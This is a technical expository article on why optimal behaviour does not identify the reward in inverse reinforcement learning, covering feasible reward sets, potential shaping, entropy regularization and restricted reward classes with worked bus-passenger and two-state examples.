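# Identifying rewards in inverse reinforcement learning without regularization: smaller reward classes and feasible reward sets

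## Why optimal behaviour does not reveal the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent may do or encounter, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In IRL, a researcher watches an agent that already behaves optimally, called the expert, and looks for a reward function that explains its behaviour. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked a version of this question in 1964, and economists took it up in the 1970s. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem the form now usual in computer science. Since a given policy is always optimal for more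 than one reward, they began by characterizing the whole set of rewards for which it is optimal.

People already use such inferred rewards at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, cites a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences that has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips. However, a reward that reproduces the trips may not be the travellers' own, for reasons that have little to do with the amount of data.

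### The decision problem and its inverse

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. An environment is an MDP without its reward.

Suppose a woman spends each day either at home or at the park, and every evening she boards one of two buses. The red bus takes her to the park and the blue bus takes her home, wherever she boards. The places are the states and the buses are the actions. A day at the park is worth 1 to her, a day at home is worth 0, and γ is 0.9.

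A policy π gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. If she always takes the red bus, then V(park) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and V(home) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The action value

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

is what she gets by taking action a once and following her policy afterwards. For the blue bus from home it comes to 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The difference Q − V is the advantage of an action, here 8.1 − 9 = −0.9. At the park the blue bus has an advantage of 9.1 − 10, again −0.9. A policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage, so always taking the red bus is optimal.

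In the inverse problem, the researcher knows S, A, P, γ and the expert's complete policy, and wants to find r. Assuming the complete policy is known is generous, since a real observer has only a finite record of trips and must estimate the policy from it. An optimal passenger makes this harder because once she is at the park she never goes home, so the record may not include her choice at home. But Cao and colleagues have a good reason to separate estimation from the inverse problem itself. More data improves an estimate of the policy, but even infinite data can't remove ambiguity that remains when the policy is fully known.

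### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The crudest case is a constant reward. If every day and every bus is worth the same to her, all policies are optimal, including the one she follows. The trouble comes from ties: an optimal agent may break them as it likes, so an indifferent passenger may happen to take the red bus every evening. (If the researcher knew that she randomizes over all her optimal actions, never taking the blue bus would rule indifference out.)

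Optimal behaviour also does not reveal the reward's scale or zero point. Multiplying r by a positive number and adding a constant, so that home is worth 3 and the park 5, does not change how any two policies compare. Because the process never ends, an added constant c raises every value by c/(1 − γ), whatever she does. If an agent could end the process, a constant bonus per step would give it a reason to keep going.

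Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function v on the states and replace the reward by

r(s,a) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Along any sequence of states the added terms cancel in pairs: γv(s′) comes off at one step and goes back on at the next. Only v of the starting state is left. Every policy gains the same amount from a given start, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for transitions between states, and showed that any change of reward beyond shaping and positive scaling may spoil the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. (They write the potential with the opposite sign, which makes no difference.)

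Shaping can change what the passenger appears to want. Set v(home) = −9 and v(park) = −10, the negatives of the passenger's values. The shaped reward is then 0 for the red bus and −0.9 for the blue bus in both places. The passenger, who liked the park under the original reward, now appears not to care where she spends the day but to dislike the blue bus.

Cao and colleagues point out that, in a known environment with fixed transitions, shaping potentials do not account for all the rewards that fit a given policy. An optimal choice shows that the chosen action is at least as good as the others, but not how much better it is. Suppose the passenger likes the park but has to pay a fare, worth c to her, each time she boards the red bus at home. Taking the red bus there remains optimal for every c up to 9. With c = 8, the advantage of the blue bus is −0.1 at home and −8.1 at the park, and no shaping,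 shift or rescaling turns that pair into the −0.9 and −0.9 she has without the fare.

| Place and bus | Likes the park | Dislikes the blue bus | Likes the park, pays 8 for the red bus at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, red | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Home, blue | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Park, red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Park, blue | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

All three women take the red bus every evening. One can even construct another reward that explains an expert's behaviour by rewarding whatever the expert does. Cao and colleagues mention a reward that is positive for the observed action in each state and zero for every other action. They allow any positive amounts, but an agent that looks ahead could then do better by taking a detour to a state with a much larger reward. If the amount is the same in every state, the construction makes any deterministic policy optimal in any environment.

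### Harmless and removable ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides these cases by whether further observation could settle them. It considers rewards that depend only on the state, and treats two as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment that could be built on those states. Two rewards are equivalent exactly when one can be obtained from the other by adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity among equivalent rewards representational ambiguity. They remove it by convention, subtracting the smallest reward and dividing by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Identifying a reward then means recovering this standard form, and ε-identifying it means recovering every component of the form to within ε.

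Amin and Singh group the constant reward with the choice of units, somewhat awkwardly, since indifference is a different preference from liking the park, not another way of writing it down. But no experiment can remove either ambiguity, because an indifferent agent may do exactly what a park-lover would do in every environment. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant. This restriction matters little in practice, since anyone who studies an agent's motives presumably believes the agent is not indifferent.

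The remaining ambiguity is experimental, meaning that one observation cannot distinguish two rewards but another might. In their example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that a square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls shows that y does matter to the agent. In a further arrangement, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the agent stays where it arrives, and we ignore what it collects on the way, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y is worth at least γ⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth for γ = 0.8.

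Potential shaping has no separate entry in this scheme because Amin and Singh consider only rewards on states, and a shaped reward usually depends on the action. Where rewards may depend on actions, shaping belongs with the experimental kind. For example, if the bus company swapped the two routes, the woman who likes the park would change to the blue bus, while the woman who dislikes the blue bus would stay on the red one and end up at home. A different change would distinguish the woman who pays a fare of 8. If the red bus from home turned back half the time, she would stay at home, while the other two would keep boarding it.

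This is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, under which shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. Their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it changes when the routes change. The numbers in the table are averages over the old routes, now attached to the buses themselves, so they stay fixed. Rawat and Rust state that two rewards averaged in this way can fit the observed behaviour equally well and still predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

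### When a copy of the policy is not enough

This ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants the task done again under the same conditions. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) aimed to have a machine perform a demonstrated task, such as driving, for which it is hard to write down how to trade off the different things a driver cares about. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states that ambiguity in a source of data is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that the data cannot separate give the same result in that use. For computing an optimal policy in the original environment, the rewards need only share their optimal policies. The three women's rewards do, but the constant reward does not, because every policy is optimal under it.

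Cao and colleagues connect the problem of predicting behaviour under changed conditions to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of econometric models. People's decision rules are optimal responses to their circumstances, so a rule fitted to the old circumstances may fail in new ones. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with so little variation over time that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. This forecast depends on the inferred preferences, and a different set that also fitted the same purchases might have supported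 a different tax.

### What entropy regularization would add

Much of the literature removes part of the ambiguity by changing what the expert maximizes. Under entropy regularization, the expert receives r plus a bonus for randomizing, equal to λ > 0 times the entropy of its action probabilities. The optimal policy then takes every action with some probability, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where Q and V include the bonus. An observer can now infer from the action frequencies how much better one action is than another. With λ = 1, the passenger who likes the park takes the red bus on 71% of evenings, which implies that it is better than the blue bus by 0.9. Even so, Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v on the states, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its value function. With n states and k actions, the policy therefore fixes n(k − 1) of the nk unknown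 rewards and leaves n open. This remaining freedom is potential shaping again, and the woman who dislikes the blue bus also takes the red one on 71% of evenings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces.

Assuming an entropy bonus therefore makes it possible to recover the magnitudes of rewards, but there are reasons not to assume one. Without the bonus, an optimal policy generically picks a single action in each state. If the expert does this, some action probabilities are zero, their logarithms are infinite, and the formula cannot be used. Experts who do vary their choices may do so for reasons other than entropy. Economists get the same choice probabilities from a person who never randomizes but reacts to things that the observer cannot see, such as rain, provided that these shocks follow the extreme value distribution.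 Normally distributed shocks would give different probabilities, and applying the usual formula to the observed frequencies would then give the wrong magnitudes. Rawat and Rust also doubt, reasonably, that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues add that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or random in the way that the standard models assume. Dropping the entropy term and assuming exact optimality therefore does not make the expert more realistic, but the inference then depends only on which action is best in each state, not on how often the expert takes the others.

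### Identifying, describing and selecting

Papers on IRL have at least three aims, which they often don't distinguish. The first is to identify the reward, which for the passenger would mean watching her after the routes have changed. The second is to describe the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards compatible with what she has done so far. The third is to select one reward from that set by some rule and use it.

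Ng and Russell described the set of rewards consistent with optimal behaviour and then chose from it, but for a long time afterwards most work focused on the choice. Amin and Singh complain that earlier work mostly devised heuristics for preferring some rewards over others as explanations, when the question was what the reward actually is. Skalse and colleagues object that the common response to ambiguity has been to add assumptions until only one reward is left. They prefer to state how much ambiguity remains under the assumptions one actually holds.

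Confusing selection of a reward with identification of the expert's reward does most harm when a result about the first looks like a result about the second. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that behaviour in a single environment only partly determines the reward, and defines one canonical reward by a least-squares criterion. An estimator can converge to such a reward without getting any closer to the expert's. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) separates the two steps. It first adds constraints that shrink the feasible set, then chooses among the remaining rewards by maximizing an objective, and notes that even the maximizer may not be unique.

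## The set of rewards compatible with an optimal policy

A policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turned this definition into a condition on the reward alone, for the case where the expert takes one action in each state and the reward depends only on the state. Such a reward is a vector R with one entry for each of the n states.

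The derivation uses two kinds of n × n matrix. P_a holds the transition probabilities of action a, so its row for state s gives the chance of each next state after taking a there. P_π holds the transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Its row for s is a copy of the row for s in P_a, where a is the action that the expert takes in s. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, which rearranges to

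V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1, and it equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. Its entry for two states s and s′ is therefore the expected number of visits to s′ by an expert that starts in s, with later visits discounted. Multiplied by 1 − γ, these entries become state occupancies, the discounted shares of time that the expert spends in each state.

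Taking action a once and following the policy afterwards is worth R + γP_aV. Following the policy throughout is worth R + γP_πV, and the expert is optimal if this is at least as much in every state, for every a. R cancels from the comparison because the expert collects it whatever it does next, and γ is only a positive factor. This leaves

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality has to hold in every row. Reading from the right, R is what each state pays, the inverse converts these payments into long-run values, and P_π − P_a is the difference that the expert's choice makes to where it goes next. In words, the expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, proves the condition in Ng and Russell's own notation, where the expert's action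 is a₁ in every state and P_π is simply the matrix for a₁.

For the bus passenger, with home listed before the park, both rows of P_π are (0, 1), since the red bus always goes to the park. The inverse has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10). The first row means that a passenger who starts at home spends one day there and a discounted total of nine days at the park. Both rows of P_π − P_blue are (−1, 1). The product gives the same condition for both states, R(park) − R(home) ≥ 0, so taking the red bus everywhere is optimal for her if and only if a day at the park is worth at least as much to her as a day at home.

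The condition is linear in R. Amin and Singh add a lower and an upper limit on each state's reward, which makes the set of solutions a convex polytope, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities. Maximising or minimising a linear function of the reward over this set is then a linear programme. A constant reward always satisfies the condition, because it gives every state the same value, which makes the left-hand side zero.

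### Rewards that depend on the action

When the reward can depend on the action, as it does for a passenger who dislikes the blue bus, it no longer cancels. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, start from the same definition of optimality but solve it for the reward. They call the result the explicit form of the feasible reward set.

The advantage of action a in state s, r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s), is zero for every action that an optimal expert takes and zero or negative for the rest. Write −ζ(s,a) for the advantage of an action that the expert never takes, so that ζ(s,a) ≥ 0 is what the expert would lose by taking it once. Moving the terms around gives

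r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − ζ(s,a)·1[π(a|s) = 0],

where the last factor is 1 if the expert never takes a in s and 0 if it sometimes does.

So every feasible reward has this form. The formula is useful because the converse also holds, meaning that any V combined with any ζ ≥ 0 produces a feasible reward. If we compute r from any such V and ζ, then for the actions the expert takes, r(s,a) plus the discounted expected V of the next state equals V(s). This is the equation for the expert's value function, and it has only one solution because I − γP_π is invertible. V is therefore the expert's value function under r, the advantage of each untaken action is −ζ(s,a), and no action has a positive advantage.

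V represents the freedom to apply potential shaping, because shaping a feasible reward with a function v adds v to V and leaves ζ unchanged. ζ is the unknown amount by which the actions not taken are worse than those taken, and the policy's optimality implies only that this amount isn't negative. Metelli and colleagues point out that, of the policy and the transition probabilities, the ζ term depends only on the policy and the V term only on the transition probabilities.

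The rewards from the bus example look like this in the new terms:

| Passenger | V(home) | V(park) | ζ(home, blue) | ζ(park, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the park | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dislikes the blue bus | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likes the park, pays 8 for the red bus at home | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Indifferent, with every reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two women differ only in V, while the woman who pays the fare also has a different ζ.

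Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the formula to undiscounted processes that end after H steps. The freedom is of the same kind, but rewards, values and costs can differ from step to step, so each step has its own V and ζ. The next state's value is taken at the following step. (Their lemma has a plus sign before this value, but the definition of the advantage requires a minus.)

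### An example with two states

In one example, an agent in state 1 or state 2 can stay or switch to the other state. Moves always succeed, γ is 0.5, and the expert switches in state 1 and stays in state 2. There are four unknown rewards.

The expert stays in state 2 forever, so V(2) = r(2,stay)/(1 − 0.5) = 2r(2,stay). It switches from state 1 to state 2 and then stays, so V(1) = r(1,switch) + 0.5V(2) = r(1,switch) + r(2,stay).

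The expert must not gain by staying in state 1 for a step. That would be worth r(1,stay) + 0.5V(1), which is at most V(1) if r(1,stay) ≤ 0.5V(1), or

r(1,stay) ≤ 0.5[r(1,switch) + r(2,stay)].

Nor may it gain by switching out of state 2, which would be worth r(2,switch) + 0.5V(1). Setting this to at most V(2) and substituting for both values gives

r(2,switch) ≤ 1.5r(2,stay) − 0.5r(1,switch).

The rewards for what the expert does can be any two numbers. Once these are fixed, each of the other two rewards has a ceiling but no floor. Two rewards that satisfy both conditions are:

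| Reward | Stay in 1 | Switch from 1 | Stay in 2 | Switch from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers state 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prefers state 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

Under the first reward, the agent gets 2 for each step it begins in state 2 and 0 for each step it begins in state 1, so it goes to state 2 and stays there. Under the second, every action in state 1 gives a higher immediate reward than any action in state 2. The agent leaves state 1 only because leaving gives an immediate reward of 4, and it doesn't return because returning gives −3. For the second reward to be compatible with this policy, the reward for staying in state 1 can be at most 2 and the reward for returning to it at most −2. The actual values are 1 and −3, so both conditions hold by a margin of 1.

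These agents have opposite preferences but behave identically at γ = 0.5, where ζ is 1 for both untaken actions under both rewards. The second reward is the first one shaped with v(1) = 2 and v(2) = −4, so the difference in preferences lies entirely in V. If γ rose to 0.9, the first agent would behave as before, but the second would stay in state 1 and accept a reward of −3 to return there from state 2, because a reward of 1 at every step would have a discounted total of 10.

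The unknown losses from actions the agent doesn't take can vary just as widely. If the first reward gave −1,000 instead of 0 for staying in state 1, the agent would still behave the same way, since it never stays there.

Under these conditions, giving positive rewards only to the expert's actions does not always make its policy optimal. If the reward is p for switching from state 1, q for staying in state 2 and zero for the other two actions, the first condition holds for all positive p and q, but the second requires p ≤ 3q. With p = 4 and q = 1, the agent would do better by repeatedly returning to state 1 to collect the reward of 4 than by staying in state 2.

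### How many quantities remain free

With n states and k actions, the reward function r has nk unknown values. The expert's value function V contributes n free numbers. If the expert's policy is deterministic, it leaves k − 1 actions untaken in each state, so ζ contributes n(k − 1) more. The total is n + n(k − 1) = nk, the same as the number of unknown values. Different pairs (V, ζ) give different reward functions, because r determines V, and r and V together determine ζ.

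The feasible set is a convex cone, because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number, or adding two feasible rewards, gives another feasible reward. The count shows that this cone has full dimension, so optimal behaviour imposes no equation on the rewards, although it rules out large parts of the reward space. If every ζ is positive, a slight change to any of the nk rewards, up or down, leaves the policy optimal.

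There is also an upper limit on how much the researcher can learn by watching a deterministic expert. Every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the cones of the kⁿ deterministic policies together cover the whole space of rewards, overlapping only where actions tie. The researcher learns only which cone contains the expert's reward. In the two-state example there are four cones, so the researcher learns two bits about four real numbers. With 100 states and 4 actions, the researcher learns at most 200 bits about 400 numbers, however long they watch.

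Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same set geometrically. They describe a policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of these shares, and the shares possible in the environment form a polytope. A weighted sum over a polytope is maximized at a corner, or along an edge or face if several policies tie, and a deterministic policy sits at a corner. The rewards for which a given point is optimal form its normal cone. They show that this cone consists of all sums of a potential-shaping term, drawn from an n-dimensional subspace, and penalties on state-action pairs the expert never visits. A feasible reward therefore stays feasible when any amount of shaping is added or subtracted, or when these penalties are increased,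 but reducing the penalties can make it infeasible.

### Ties between actions

An expert that takes more than one action in a state reveals more about its reward than one that always takes the same action. Every action it takes must have an advantage of zero, so each additional one turns an inequality into an equation and reduces the dimension of the feasible set by one. In the two-state example, if the expert sometimes stays in state 1 and sometimes switches, then r(1,stay) equals 0.5[r(1,switch) + r(2,stay)], and the feasible set has three dimensions instead of four. In general, if the expert takes m(s) different actions in state s, the dimension is n plus the sum of k − m(s) over all states.

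In the extreme case, the expert takes every action in every state, and only the n numbers in V remain free. But the remaining rewards are all shaped versions of the zero reward, so the researcher has learned that the expert is indifferent between all actions. The frequency of each action adds no information, because an exactly optimal agent that switches 90% of the time is just as indifferent between staying and switching as one that switches half the time.

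A deterministic expert may also be indifferent between the action it takes and another one, and its policy does not reveal the tie. In that case ζ is zero for the other action and the reward lies on the boundary of the cone. The researcher could assume that the expert has no such ties, which requires every ζ to be strictly positive and excludes the constant rewards. This narrows the set very little, since it removes only the boundary and ζ can still be arbitrarily small. If all the untaken actions have strictly negative advantages, a deterministic expert's policy is the only optimal one. Metelli and colleagues state this without limiting it to deterministic policies, but if the expert mixes two actions in some state, any other mixture of the two is also optimal.

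### Equalities from entropy regularization

An expert that receives an entropy bonus also takes every action in every state, but its frequencies are informative. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, under which the policy π and a freely chosen value function v together fix the reward, gives that reward explicitly:

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) + λ log π(a|s).

This is the formula of Metelli and colleagues with λ log π(a|s) in place of −ζ(s,a). The researcher knew only the sign of ζ(s,a), but can compute λ log π(a|s) from the policy. Only the n values of v remain free, compared with nk free quantities without the bonus.

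The formula for the optimal policy under an entropy bonus leaves only one candidate for r once π and v are given. What needs proof is that v really is the value function under that reward. Cao and colleagues let g(s) be the true value minus v(s), divided by λ, and show that

exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s′|s,a)g(s′)).

The right-hand side is an average, so it is at least exp(γ min g). In the state where g is smallest, this gives min g ≥ γ min g, so min g is not negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g is not positive. Hence g is zero everywhere.

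In the two-state example with λ = 1, an agent under the first reward in the table moves to state 2, or stays there, 73% of the time. From this, the researcher can infer that doing so is better than the alternative by exactly 1 in both states, which rules out the version where staying in state 1 is worth −1,000. But shaping doesn't change these frequencies, so an agent under the second reward behaves the same way, and the researcher still can't tell which state the agent prefers.

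The theorem holds even when the bonus is small, but the result is then hard to use. In this example, the agent takes the inferior action about once in 22,000 choices when λ is 0.1, about once in 485 million when λ is 0.05, and never when λ is 0. The equalities therefore disappear in the limit, and long before that, measuring the frequencies they require would take more time than a researcher has.

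Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this result depends on the kind of regularization. They consider a single state with two actions that are worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, the agent takes the better action 88% of the time, and the gap of 2 can be recovered from the odds. With a penalty of half the sum of its squared action probabilities instead, the agent takes the better action every time. It would do the same for any gap of 1 or more, so its behaviour again gives only a lower bound on the gap. Entropy prevents this because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the optimal policy gives every action some probability.

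Even with entropy regularization, the equalities can fail if the agent has to obey a constraint. In another of their examples, a safety rule prevents the agent from choosing the better action more than three quarters of the time, and the agent chooses it exactly that often. A researcher unaware of the rule would infer from the 3 to 1 odds that the gap is 1.1, when it is actually 2. Even knowing the rule, the researcher could conclude only that the gap is at least 1.1.

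### States the expert never reaches

The count of free quantities was for an expert whose policy is optimal in every state, including those it never visits. An expert that maximizes only its total reward from a given starting state doesn't need to act optimally in states it won't reach. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, define optimality from the starting state and show that a reward is then feasible exactly when the expert's actions are optimal in every state it reaches with positive probability.

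The linear programme in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* shows what this changes. A reward is feasible if some function v on the states meets two requirements. First, v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) must be at least r(s,a) for every state and action, so no policy can earn more than v. Second, the expert's expected total reward must equal the expected v of the starting state, so the expert earns as much as any policy could. The slack in the first requirement is ζ(s,a). The slacks, weighted by the time the expert spends on each state-action pair, add up to the expert's shortfall, apart from a factor of 1 − γ. The shortfall is therefore zero only if ζ is zero for every pair the expert visits. In a state the expert never reaches, every action may have a positive ζ, including the one its policy prescribes there.

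This makes the feasible set larger, though it already had full dimension. Suppose the expert in the two-state example starts in state 2 and stays. The condition on r(2,switch) still applies, but the one on r(1,stay) gives way to a weaker requirement, that leaving state 2 in order to stay in state 1 forever must not pay:

r(2,switch) + r(1,stay) ≤ 2r(2,stay).

Under the first reward in the table, staying in state 1 could previously be worth at most 1 but can now be worth up to 2. If it is worth 1.5, for example, the agent would stay in whichever state it started in. A researcher who sees the agent only in state 2 cannot distinguish it from one that would leave state 1 at the first opportunity.

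## Reducing the number of unknowns in the reward

A researcher often knows something about the expert before watching it. The bus passenger may care only where a bus goes, not which bus she takes, and a firm presumably cares about its profits. Such knowledge narrows the reward class, the set of rewards that the researcher considers possible before seeing any behaviour. The full class has nk unknowns. Without entropy regularization, watching an optimal policy is usually not enough to identify the reward even in a class with only three unknowns.

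### Three common restrictions

If the reward depends only on the state, as in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and in Amin and Singh's work, n unknowns remain. This restriction rules out most potential shaping.

In a linear reward class, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features,

r(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + … + w_d f_d(s,a),

and only the d weights are unknown. For a driver, the features might be speed and the distance to the car ahead. Any reward at all is linear if every state-action pair has its own feature, a point that Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, make about games. The assumption therefore has content only when d is smaller than nk.

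Economists more often use an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward they set to zero. This leaves n(k − 1) unknowns. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the idea to Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002 and gives the example of John Rust's study of bus engines, where the anchor action is replacing the engine. The cost of a new engine is part of the model, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. (An anchor with a known reward other than zero would also fix the units.)

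### Why a smaller class still leaves a cone

Take a linear class with d features, none of them redundant, and suppose that the expert's policy is strictly optimal for some weights w* in the class. This means that every action the expert doesn't take would cost it something. For a fixed policy, the value function is a matrix times the reward, so advantages are linear in the reward and hence in the weights. Each untaken action gives one inequality,

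c(s,a)·w ≤ 0,

where the d numbers in c(s,a) are the changes in the discounted total of each feature if the expert takes a once in s and then returns to its policy.

At w* all these products are strictly negative. There are finitely many of them and they change continuously with w, so they all stay negative under any small enough change to w*. The set of compatible weights therefore contains a d-dimensional ball around w*. Like the full feasible set, it is a cone, and it has dimension d because it contains this ball.

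The size of the ball depends on how much value the untaken actions would lose. If each would lose at least m, the policy stays optimal when every reward changes by up to m(1 − γ)/2. A change of at most δ in each reward moves V and Q by at most δ/(1 − γ) each, so the advantage, which is their difference, moves by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

State-only rewards are a linear class with n features, one for each state, and anchored rewards are one with n(k − 1), so the argument covers both. Fixing the scale removes one dimension of the cone. Fixing the zero point removes another if the class contains the constant rewards. The numbers that remain open are:

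| Reward class | Unknowns | Still open after one policy | With 100 states and 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reward | nk | nk − 2 | 398 |
| Anchor action at zero | n(k − 1) | n(k − 1) − 1 | 299 |
| State-only | n | n − 2 | 98 |
| Linear, with constants | d | d − 2 | 1 for d = 3 |
| Linear, without constants | d | d − 1 | 2 for d = 3 |

A single reward remains only in very small classes, where d is 1, or where d is 2 and the class contains the constants. In the d = 2 case, every reward is a constant plus a multiple of one function g, so ignoring constants and positive scaling, the only possibilities are g, its negative and indifference. The researcher chooses g, and the expert's behaviour only decides between g and its negative, which is one bit of information.

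### The restrictions in two small examples

In the two-state example, γ is 0.5 and the expert switches from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. If the reward depends only on the state, with r₁ for state 1 and r₂ for state 2, the two conditions for this policy become

r₁ ≤ 0.5(r₁ + r₂) and r₂ ≤ 1.5r₂ − 0.5r₁.

Both conditions reduce to r₁ ≤ r₂. Apart from constant rewards, the only compatible reward is (0, 1) when scaled to run from 0 to 1. So the agent prefers state 2, provided that its reward is state-only. The agent that prefers state 1 but gets a reward of 4 for leaving it behaves in exactly the same way, so the researcher excludes it by assuming a state-only reward, not by observing behavior.

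If the reward now depends on the action and "stay" is the anchor action, the unknowns are p, the reward for switching from state 1, and q, the reward for switching from state 2. The conditions become p ≥ 0 and q ≤ −0.5p, which define a two-dimensional cone. If we fix the scale by setting q to −1, p can still be anything from 0 to 2.

State-only rewards did well here because, with only two states, nothing is left undetermined after scaling. With three states, many different rewards can still fit. Suppose that an agent can move from any state to any other or stay where it is, and that the expert always goes to state 3. Since every state offers the same choices, a state-only reward fits exactly when state 3 is worth at least as much as each of the others. After scaling, (0, x, 1) and (x, 0, 1) both fit for every x from 0 to 1. State 2 is nearly as good as state 3 under (0, 0.9, 1) but is the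 worst state under (0.9, 0, 1). If state 3 closed, an agent with the first reward would move to state 2 and an agent with the second would move to state 1, but while state 3 is open both go there, so the researcher can't tell which agent they are watching.

A researcher could get a unique answer by assuming that the reward is a constant plus a multiple of some score, but part of that answer would come from the score rather than from the expert's behaviour. For example, if the score is 0 for state 1, 0.3 for state 2 and 1 for state 3, the behaviour then implies the reward (0, 0.3, 1). The expert would have behaved the same way if the reward for state 2 were 0.8.

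Ties shrink the cone, as they do for unrestricted rewards. If an expert sometimes goes to state 2 and sometimes to state 3, it must value them equally, which leaves only (0, 1, 1), apart from constant rewards.

### What entropy regularization changes

With an entropy bonus, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, so the rewards that fit the policy form a flat n-dimensional set in a space of nk dimensions. A d-dimensional class that contains the true reward will typically meet this set only at that reward, up to a constant, as long as n + d is at most nk, just as a line typically crosses a plane at one point. Without the bonus, the rewards that fit the policy form a solid cone, and a line passing through the inside of a cone shares a whole stretch with it.

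*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for linear reward classes, two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of a curvature matrix. This matrix contains the second derivatives of the agent's best achievable total with respect to the weights w. Without the bonus, that total is the largest of finitely many linear functions of w, one for each deterministic policy. Inside the cone of weights for which a given policy is optimal, the total has no curvature, so every direction is in the kernel.

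The anchor action shows the difference in numbers. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero, the explicit form of the feasible set gives

V(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a₀)V(s′) + ζ(s,a₀),

where ζ(s,a₀) is the loss from taking the anchor action. With the bonus, the known quantity −λ log π(a₀|s) takes its place. As Kang shows, the equation then has exactly one solution, because γ is below 1, and V and the policy together determine every other reward.

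In the two-state example with λ = 1, the agent stays in state 1 with probability 0.27 and in state 2 with probability 0.73, and the negative logarithms of these probabilities are 1.31 and 0.31. So V(1) = 0.5V(1) + 1.31, which gives V(1) = 2.63, and similarly V(2) = 0.63. The reward for switching from state 1 is then p = log 0.73 + 2.63 − 0.5 × 0.63 = 2, and the reward for switching back is q = −2. Without the bonus, the researcher knew only that p ≥ 0 and q ≤ −0.5p.

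Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. This is right within one environment, because we can shape any reward so that the anchor action is worth zero. But the two agents with opposite preferences get the same anchored reward, 2 for leaving state 1 and −2 for returning. If γ rose to 0.9 and there were no bonus, an agent maximizing this reward would go to state 2 and stay there, while the agent that prefers state 1 would do the opposite. A researcher who wants to predict behaviour under new conditions therefore has to believe that staying is worth nothing in both states, which is a substantive claim about the agent.

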